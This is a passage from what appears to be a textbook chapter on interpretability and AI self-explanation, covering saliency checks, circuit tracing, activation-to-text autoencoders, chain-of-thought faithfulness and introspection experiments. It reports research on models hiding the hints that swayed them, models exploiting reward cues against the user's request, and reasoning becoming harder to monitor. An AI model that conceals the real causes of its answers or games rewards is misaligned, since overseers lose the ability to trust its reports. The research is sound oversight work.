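In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such heat maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back towards the input, and redrew the heat map after each step. A map that explains the trained network should change a great deal as the learned weights are replaced.

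The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Those from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values at each layer on the way back, stayed almost the same after the upper layers were randomised, as did those from guided backpropagation combined with Grad-CAM. These nearly unchanged maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained classifier. People had found them convincing because they traced the object's outline, but that outline was already in the picture. Integrated gradients also kept a visible outline, because the method multiplies the gradient by the input's difference from the baseline.

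Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found the same insensitivity to later layers in most methods that modify the backward pass, including several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation. They traced it, for some of these methods, to repeated multiplication by matrices without negative entries. After enough layers, the result has nearly the same pattern regardless of the signal that started at the output.

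Binder and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that uninformative noise can easily pass the test, and that parts of the network with strong activations tend to stay influential after the layers above them are randomized. Even a good heat map should therefore change only to a limited degree. Failing the test badly is a reason to distrust a method, but passing it doesn't establish mechanism fidelity.

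Researchers have since found the same problem well beyond heat maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists reports of plausible explanations for random networks from almost every family of inside methods, including some that alter the network and observe the effect. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against an explicit alternative hypothesis, such as a random network.

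### Rules proved from the weights

An explainer who has the weights can also prove rules. Suppose a small network applies the lender's rule by adding 2 × income, 1 × low debt and 1 × long employment, and approving if the total is at least 3. If income and low debt are both 1, they contribute 3. Employment can add any value from 0 to 1, so the total must lie between 3 and 4. A refusal would require a total below 3, so high income and low debt guarantee approval whatever the employment record contains.

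Thrun extended this kind of proof to networks with several layers. Thrun's algorithm gives each unit an interval of possible activations. The proposed rule sets the input intervals, and the opposite of the rule's conclusion sets the output interval. The algorithm then narrows the intervals, working forwards from the inputs and backwards from the output, by using linear programming to find the highest and lowest value each unit can still have. If an interval becomes empty, the opposite conclusion is impossible and the rule is proved. To find general rules, the algorithm starts with a single example, widens its input intervals a little at a time, and rechecks the proof each time.

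Thrun extracted rules from a network that had learned where the tip of a five-jointed robot arm would be for given joint angles. The arm stood on a table, so some positions would have damaged it. Under one rule, the arm is safe whenever the second joint is at or below 90.5° and the third is at or below 27.3°, whatever the other three joints do. That rule covered 17.1% of all joint configurations. The first 10 rules covered 30.2%, the first 1,000 covered 61.6%, and 10,000 covered 84.4%. (Thrun also writes that 11 rules cover more than half, which doesn't match the paper's table.) The remaining configurations lay near the curved boundary between safe and unsafe positions, where no finite number of box-shaped rules can cover every case.

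The algorithm also misses some true rules because it handles each layer of weights separately. If one hidden unit always falls by as much as another rises, their sum is constant, but an analysis that uses only each unit's range allows both to be high at once. Thrun remarked that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that every network has an accurate and compact set of rules.

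Modern formal explanation methods use a solver to find a minimal sufficient set of input values. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) starts with every value fixed and releases them one at a time. For the approved applicant, the solver releases employment and searches for a refusal. None exists, so employment stays free. It then releases debt and finds a refusal, for somebody with high debt and short employment, so debt is fixed again. The same happens with income. The result is {income, debt}, although releasing debt first would have given {income, employment}. The solver's check covers every value the released inputs could take, whereas ReX checks its sets with a single masking colour.

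Proving the guarantee takes a lot of computation. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) showed that checking properties of this kind is NP-complete for networks of rectified linear units, the common type that outputs either zero or its input. Each unit can be on or off, so a network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. The *Reluplex* solver handled aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 such units. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2023) produced verified explanations for small pictures of handwritten digits, traffic signs and runways, and limited how far each released pixel could change. Language models have billions of weights and are far too large for this method.

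A formal explanation also depends only on which inputs lead to which outputs, so the two lenders' programs have exactly the same formal explanations, even though the solver reads every weight to find them.

### Changing a value inside

An engineer can tell the programs apart by changing an intermediate value and watching the output. For the approved applicant, setting the first program's intermediate result to "no" turns approval into refusal. In a neural network, this experiment is usually done by activation patching. The researcher runs the network on two different inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes to match. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, value such interventions because the test is separate from the explanation, so a wrong explanation can fail it.

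The second program shows how an intervention can mislead. If the engineer disables either check alone, the approval stands, so neither check seems to have mattered. The same problem arose in explaining from outside why the walker was soaked, when both the rain and a passing car had soaked him. The engineer has to disable both checks together to see their effect, but a large network has far too many combinations of parts to try them all.

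The engineer also has to decide which values to alter. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by letting the representations overlap. Researchers have therefore looked for other units to analyse.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few recurring directions, called features. For an activation h, it produces ĥ = b + Σ_k a_k v_k, where the v_k are the directions, a_k is the strength of each and b is a constant. Training minimises

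‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_k |a_k|

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, pushes most of the strengths to zero. Someone then looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and gives the feature a name, such as "Texas".

Šekrst and Geld point out that the formula does not reward features that people can understand. Researchers name the features afterwards, and each name is a guess. They test a name by using it to predict when the feature will be active, but a name can pass that test if it describes something that tends to occur alongside the real trigger, and then fail on new data.

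The reconstruction is also imperfect. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a language model's activations at one layer with the output of one of the best sparse autoencoders then available would usually make the model predict text no better than one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. That comment is about two years old, and newer autoencoders may do better. The features omitted part of what the network used, and a study of how features interact across layers would accumulate the losses from many such replacements.

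### From Dallas to Austin

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic used learned features to trace whole computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its language models. *Circuit Tracing*, the method paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes a replacement model in which a cross-layer transcoder substitutes for part of the original network. Transcoders are the simplified stand-ins from Olah's toy example. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the activations at one layer and contributes to the outputs of that layer and all later ones.

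For a particular prompt, the researchers keep the original model's attention pattern, which determines how information moves between words. They also add a correction for the transcoder's errors, so that the result exactly matches the original on that prompt. The resulting model is simple enough that they can calculate how much each feature contributed to each later feature. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows leading from the words of the prompt to the output, and the researchers remove the weak ones.

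In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". It also had a weaker path directly from Dallas to Austin. To test the intermediate step, the researchers replaced the Texas features in the original model with California features, and the model answered "Sacramento".

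That is good evidence for the two-step path, because the answer came from the original model, not the replacement. Šekrst and Geld accept it as the best available standard but caution that the altered features belong to the transcoder, which may reach the same outputs by different steps than the original model does.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. Without the corrections, the largest replacement that Ameisen and colleagues built for an 18-layer research model chose the same next word as the original only about half the time. The corrections restore the original model's output, but nobody can interpret them, so large corrections hide part of the computation. Because the researchers copy the attention pattern from the original model, the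 graph also doesn't explain why the model attended to one word and not another.

There may also be no single right circuit to find. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, another paper from 2025, Méloux and colleagues studied how networks computed a simple logical function, using networks small enough to test every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, a single circuit could support several interpretations, and different algorithms could pass the same causal tests. Two researchers with full access could therefore run every test correctly and still reach different explanations. Interventions rule out many more explanations than queries do, but they may still leave more than one.

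### Activations translated into words

Attribution graphs take a lot of work for each prompt, which has encouraged researchers to find quicker ways to read activations. A lens converts an activation in a middle layer into a list of words that it seems to represent. The oldest, the logit lens, applies the model's final step to a middle layer as if it were the last. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a newer one, the J++ lens, which uses the average effect of middle-layer activations on later output and discards groups of activations that give noisy results. In their preliminary tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier lenses.

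Other methods produce whole sentences. *LatentQA* trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations, and researchers now call such a model an activation oracle. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) lists the training questions, which all have known answers. Some are about a hidden instruction given to the other model, some need only a yes or no, and others ask for the words before or after the activation.

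An oracle may fail to mention something that is in the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports blind spots for particular concepts after further training, so an omission is weak evidence that a concept is absent. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that an oracle's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can be trained without questions that have known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built one from two modified copies of the model they wanted to explain. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation h where a word would normally go and writes a short description z. The other, the reconstructor, predicts h from z alone. Training reduces the average error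 ‖h − AR(z)‖², where AR(z) is the reconstructor's prediction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with larger rewards for smaller errors.

Anthropic acknowledges in its announcement that nobody knows what an activation "really" means, so the round trip has to substitute for a direct check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the round trip as 1 minus the ratio of its error to the error from always guessing the average activation. The score was 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training on text summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 for the finished NLAs.

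Accurately reconstructing an activation from its description doesn't show that the description is true. A code that only the reconstructor could decode would also satisfy the objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. Šekrst and Geld make the more basic objection that a sentence can carry enough information to identify an activation without correctly describing what the activation does.

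Some independent checks have supported the NLA's descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. The rhyme changed to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Replacing the activation with the reconstructed one had no effect on Opus 4.6, perhaps because the plan was stored partly elsewhere.

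In another case, a tool returned 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this, and showed that both numbers influenced the model's answer but that its own had more influence.

A test with rewards is harder to interpret. The user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and added the resulting difference to the activation, after which the model gave more odd numbers. They take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld reply that the altered activation may have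 worked like an altered instruction, so the result shows that the activation influenced the choice but not that it was a belief. The model's tendency to give even numbers was also fragile and did not seem to reproduce on Anthropic's public service.

### How much of the text is true

NLA descriptions contain many invented details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the four NLAs that Anthropic released for openly available models. One judge, a language model, was given only the description and answered classification questions about features of the original text, such as its topic or tense. Another judge compared each claim in the description with that text.

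| Model explained | Classification questions answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

The descriptions were informative, but most of their claims were unsupported. In one example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three wrong names. A wrong name still indicates to the reconstructor that the passage is about somebody's real name, so it can earn a reward.

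These percentages measure agreement with the text, which can differ from agreement with the model's computation. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Its NLA kept referring to Russian before the prompt contained any plausible clue. A judge checking those references against the prompt would have marked them unsupported, but they correctly described what the model was representing. The references led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. The researchers look for themes that recur over many words and distrust single details.

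More training doesn't reliably help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues trained three NLAs themselves, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. They also found that some informative descriptions earn the verbaliser no reward. For example, if an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, the description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities. But the average of the remaining two is still zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no closer than before. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to clean up, which makes the same description useful. It kept much of the gain in information with less growth in unsupported claims.

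Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried a more direct remedy, using a language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones for the last 50 rounds of training. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but using the reward throughout training made them vague. They also found that the NLAs got worse at revealing the methods behind a model's mental arithmetic after the first 100 of 500 rounds, even though reconstruction kept improving.

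In one test, Bazzani and Mossing checked whether the NLA's description revealed that a misleading mark had caused a model's wrong answer, which is close to the question an explanation usually has to answer. They prompted Qwen3-8B with 30 multiple-choice questions that had the correct option marked, then one that had a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether the answer changed. Performance on this test stopped improving early, and none of their changes to the method helped much. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. If so, an outside test that removes the mark and runs the model again is a better way to find out.

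An NLA is an odd kind of inside explanation. It describes a real activation, but the description comes from another large neural network that nobody can follow, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves call it a black box. It might infer things that the activation doesn't contain. It also generates about 500 tokens (words or word fragments) for every activation, so the researchers consider it impractical to cover a whole transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens.

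### The change of priorities in December 2026

These trade-offs have changed what the leading research groups work on. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems where it could measure progress directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, 3 December 2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, by splitting them into readable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

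Part of the reason is that outside evidence is getting weaker. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Investigators also need to find out why models have misbehaved in real incidents, including attacks on other people's computer systems. Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating activations into text has worked well enough for Anthropic to build production monitors on it. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

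Some researchers are more hopeful about interpreting a model's neurons directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread the early evidence for superposition. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in an old image classifier made sense, but Cammarata finds 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret in a network of the same size, trained on the same data, with ordinary improvements to the architecture. The essay proposes, as a working hypothesis, that this also holds for language models. If it does, researchers could study the original neurons instead of relying on transcoders, which may compute things differently. Readable neurons would make interventions easier to choose, but researchers would still have to show which neurons produced a particular answer.

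## Is a system's own verbal account of its reasoning an inside explanation?

Anyone can ask a language model for its reasons, without the full access and special tools needed to read a network's activations. Suppose a lender uses a language model to assess applications, and the model writes "High income and low debt, so approve." This sentence is an output, so someone who reads it still has only black-box access. It looks like an inside explanation because the system that wrote it also made the decision. But if the model approved the loan because of the applicant's postcode, the sentence would not reveal that.

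*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, compares self-explaining language models with MYCIN, a 1970s medical expert system that could explain its advice. MYCIN's explanations came from the rules it had applied, so they were clearly inside explanations. A language model has no list of rules to look up. It writes its reasons as it writes everything else, by predicting what comes next, and its training text is full of people giving plausible reasons. Its account is an inside explanation only to the extent that the words depend on the computation they describe, which researchers have to test.

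### Reasons given before and after the answer

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the answer can depend on the reasoning before it. When it does, the chain of thought is a step in the computation. A justification written after the answer can't have helped produce it. The model could put one together from the application and the verdict, as an outsider would.

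Researchers test whether an answer depends on the reasoning by editing the reasoning. They might change "low debt" to "high debt", let the model continue from there, and see whether it still approves the loan. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Lanham and colleagues shortened, corrupted and paraphrased the reasoning of Claude models in 2023, and found that its influence on the answer varied substantially between tasks.

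A model's written reasoning can influence its answer and still mislead the reader. For example, an applicant's postcode might lead the model to write a one-sided case for approval, and that case might then produce the approval. Editing the reasoning would change the answer, but the reasoning never mentions the postcode. A faithful account therefore has to influence the answer and also mention the causes that mattered.

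### The hint test

The hint test checks the second condition. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a cue pointing to one option. If the model switches to that option, the cue probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one version, in which the correct answer to every example question in the prompt was the first option, and the models followed the pattern. Young reports that the models' explanations left out such influences.

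In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the test to two models trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. The researchers added six kinds of hint to exam questions. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

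Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The five hints that added text led the models to switch answers 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning relied on the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference. A second method accepted any reasoning that contained telltale words, such as "professor", and sent the rest to a panel of three language models.

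| Hint | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from a stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

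The gap for the professor is probably large because a model can mention a hint without acknowledging that it relied on it. If the reasoning mentions the professor's opinion, dismisses it and then reaches the same answer as if independently, a keyword search will find the mention, but the reasoning still doesn't show why the answer changed.

DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, scored 39% in Anthropic's and 74.8% in Young's, so Young's higher rates don't show that models have become more open. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, and the provider may have updated the model. As with other measures of faithfulness, the result depends on the test. The 12 models date from early 2026 or before, so the rates may not hold for the strongest current models.

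A user who sees only the final answer learns much less than one who also sees the reasoning trace. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young also describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

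The hint test covers only cues planted by the researcher. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions instead. If a model answers "yes" both when asked whether X is larger than Y and when asked whether Y is larger than X, and argues differently each time, at least one argument is a rationalisation. However, Young cites Baker and colleagues' argument that a chain of thought can help people detect misbehaviour even if it doesn't exactly match the internal computation.

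### Can a model predict itself better than an observer can?

People usually know that they are hungry without watching themselves eat. Philosophers call this privileged access, and a language model with something similar could supply information that questioning from outside could not reveal. Researchers test for it by comparing the model's statements about itself with statements about it from a second model that has the same evidence.

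Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict properties of their own answers without first writing the answers out. For example, a model might have to name the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". If it would continue with "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first, and tested both on new kinds of question.

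Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama 70B predicting GPT-4o's. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap. The researchers also trained GPT-4o on another model's answers, which changed its behaviour. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although it hadn't been trained to predict the new behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a similar effect, in which models described their current behaviour better than the fixed, outdated descriptions they had trained on did.

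Binder and colleagues suspect that the model briefly simulates its own answer and then works out the property from it. That would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the main character of a story they would write. It would also limit the result's value as an explanation, because a model that simulates its answer can report what it would do without having any information about why. An outsider could get the same prediction by running the model.

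*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that one model may predict itself better than the other does only because the two differ in training data or built-in tendencies. Testing the pair in both directions rules out a difference in general ability, but not these other differences.

Some self-reports use no private information. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a test in which a model wrote a sentence and then estimated its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was. Another model that read the same text estimated the temperature just as well.

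### Training models to report causes

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer three kinds of question: what a feature inside the network responds to, what replacing an activation would do, and whether removing a hint would change the answer. The correct replies came from experiments on the network, so the training rewarded statements about causes.

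On the hint questions, Qwen3-8B exactly predicted the effect on its own answers in 83.4% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data about Qwen, exactly predicted the effect on Qwen's answers in 58.1%. The gap was smaller for replaced activations, where Qwen scored 64.0% and Llama 54.1%. Without training, Qwen scored 8.9% on the hint questions, mostly because it rarely predicted that its answer would change.

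Their results on features suggest that resemblance explains part of this advantage. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 at describing its own features. The older Llama-3-8B, a close relative, scored 77.0 on the same features, while Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Li and colleagues also found that explainers did better the more closely their activations resembled the target's. Llama-3.1-8B did have an advantage over Qwen3-8B, but Llama-3-8B shared it, so the advantage doesn't reflect access that only the model itself has.

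Other experiments found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. When Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama 70B, Llama scored 74.5% and GPT-4o scored 76.5%. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used behaviour that arose naturally instead of planted hints. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers' system renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared only once in 30 attempts. Thousands of such experiments gave the researchers a record of which changes to a prompt affected a model's behaviour.

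Training on this record made models much better at predicting how a change would affect them, but they only matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same conversation and had no special training. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also predicted each other as well as they predicted themselves. Li and colleagues used nearly the same models, so the choice of model is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The length of the behaviour might explain it, because Li and colleagues' hints affected a single letter, which a model could simulate in one step, while many of Karvonen and colleagues' cases involved whole responses.

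Free-form explanations were less reliable than yes-or-no predictions. Karvonen and colleagues found that, after training, these explanations helped weak models predict what the explained model would do but misled strong models with specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

### Concepts injected from outside

A researcher can also add a representation to a model's activations and check whether the model reports it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's activations for a request about a particular word and subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference is a direction that represents the word. Lindsey then added this direction to the model's activations while asking the model whether it detected an "injected thought".

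Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so the model couldn't have worked out the answer by reading its own text. Injections also didn't make the model say "yes" more often to unrelated questions. In one failed trial, with "ocean" injected, the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

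In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's earlier reply and then asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its later account evidently depended on earlier internal states, which makes it partly an inside explanation. The claim of intent was also false, since Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent intention.

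In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection test with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent responses but named the right concept in only 13.9%. When it named a wrong concept, that concept was "apple" 74.8% of the time. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without reliably detecting what it is. The effect also depends heavily on the wording and the layer. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injected thought in a different model as in itself.

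In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question whether even detecting an injection shows introspection. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but its activations were left unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these prompts as injections, and still confused the two when "textual manipulation" was one of the options. Singh and colleagues think the models may be responding to anything irregular. They note that a simple alarm triggered by unusually large activations would also detect injections, without representing anything about the system's own thoughts.

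*Latent Introspection* (2026) offers a partial reply. The researchers stopped the injection before asking the question and had the model pick the concept's number from a freshly shuffled list. An urge to say the word wouldn't by itself produce the right number, yet the answers still carried information about the concept. The paper also argues that a model that confuses prompts with injections may have access to its state but not to where that state came from. That would still be a serious gap in an explanation, because a lender wants to know what caused the decision.

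### When a car gives its reasons

In 2018, Kim and colleagues distinguished two kinds of written explanation for self-driving cars. One was tied to the controller's attention, the parts of the image that most influenced its driving decisions. The other was a rationalisation, which only had to fit the scene and the manoeuvre. Attention identifies those parts of the image but doesn't show how the controller used them.

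Newer driving models write their reasoning before planning a path, so the text could influence the decision. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, for example, write one sentence such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck", and a second component then generates the path. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the path follows the text in four such models.

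They kept the camera images fixed and edited the text. They deleted it, replaced it with filler, or rewrote the decision, for example from left to right. Any change of wording can disturb a network, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. They then compared the remaining change in the path with the change from blanking the cameras. In a separate test, they checked whether the path from the unedited text ended on the side the text had named. These are the results for three models on the same set of real driving scenes, with the first two columns as a percentage of the camera effect:

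| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 scenes |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | Under 1% | 19% | 71 of 155 scenes |

AutoVLA's text predicted the direction well, even though removing the text had more effect than reversing its meaning. This is probably because the same scene shapes both the text and the path. The text has good output fidelity for direction, but it isn't a good guide to the mechanism. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more to the meaning of its text, yet the side it named predicted the direction no better than chance. Telling ORION, the fourth model, to do the opposite had no more effect than a paraphrase.

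In the editing test, a small response to false text doesn't prove that the original text had no effect, because a car that detects a truck on its right should ignore an instruction to go right. The direction test may also underrate the Alpamayo models, since a car that nudges around an obstacle and returns to its lane can end up on either side.

Manalu and colleagues also erased from the images the object named in the model's stated reason. The text then consistently left out the object, so it did depend on what the cameras showed. But the path didn't always change when the text did. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right to nudging left while the path stayed about the same.

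Good answers about causes don't guarantee good driving decisions either. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could identify which objects in a scene affected the car. At a green light, for instance, the light matters now, a pedestrian on the pavement would matter after stepping into the road, and a parked car on the shoulder doesn't matter. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly. The models' scores didn't correlate significantly with how well their planned paths adapted when the researchers described a change to the scene, though a sample of 13 models could miss a modest correlation.

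Writing out reasons may still improve driving. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, separate functional reasoning, which improves the result, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached it. They compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 examples. The driving paths often improved even where the written reasoning had stayed the same or become worse.

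Foutter and colleagues then trained a driving model with a critic that rewards agreement between the scene, each step of the reasoning and the path. The resulting model scored 18% higher on their measure of faithfulness than one trained only to reduce errors in the path, and it responded more to unusual changes in the scene. They also prove that a perfect judge of consistency would pass every faithful account but could also pass some unfaithful ones, since a model can write a consistent explanation without using it to compute the path.

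## How can a classifier combine an opaque part with a transparent one?

A designer who expects people to ask for reasons can make part of the classifier readable from the start, commonly in one of two ways. In a gated classifier, written rules decide the cases that fit them, and a black box decides the rest. In a serial classifier, a neural network predicts named concepts, such as "low debt", for every case, and a simple model decides from those concepts. Both are hybrid systems, in which the transparent part, unlike a surrogate, does some of the deciding.

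### Rules for some cases and a black box for the rest

Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, define a gated classifier by a transparent model h_s, a black box h_c and a region Ω of possible inputs:

f(x) = h_s(x) if x is in Ω, and h_c(x) otherwise

The transparency ratio is the probability that a case falls in Ω. Researchers estimate it as the share of test cases that fall in Ω. If the transparent model is a list of rules, Ω is the set of inputs that match at least one rule, so anyone who can read the rules can see which cases go to the black box.

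Suppose a lender has 1,000 applications, and its rules decide 700 of them.

| | Cases | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided by rules | 700 | 644 | 92% |
| Decided by the black box | 300 | 255 | 85% |
| Gated classifier as a whole | 1,000 | 899 | 89.9% |
| Black box alone | 1,000 | 910 | 91% |

The transparency ratio is 0.7 because the rules decide 700 of the 1,000 applications. If the black box handled all 1,000, it would get 910 right, made up of 255 of the 300 it already handles and 655 of the other 700. The rules get 644 of those 700 right, so the lender makes 11 more mistakes by using them, but anyone can check those 700 decisions.

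The other 300 applicants receive a decision and can learn that no rule matched their case. The lender could add a LIME or SHAP explanation, with all the weaknesses of those methods. Decisions about these 300 are also wrong more often, at 15% against 8% for the rest. The black box would make the same errors without the gated design, but the design gives readable reasons mostly to people whose cases are easy.

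Training has to balance accuracy, simplicity and transparency. Ferry and colleagues write the objective as a sum to minimise:

share of errors + λ × number of rules + β × share of cases left to the black box

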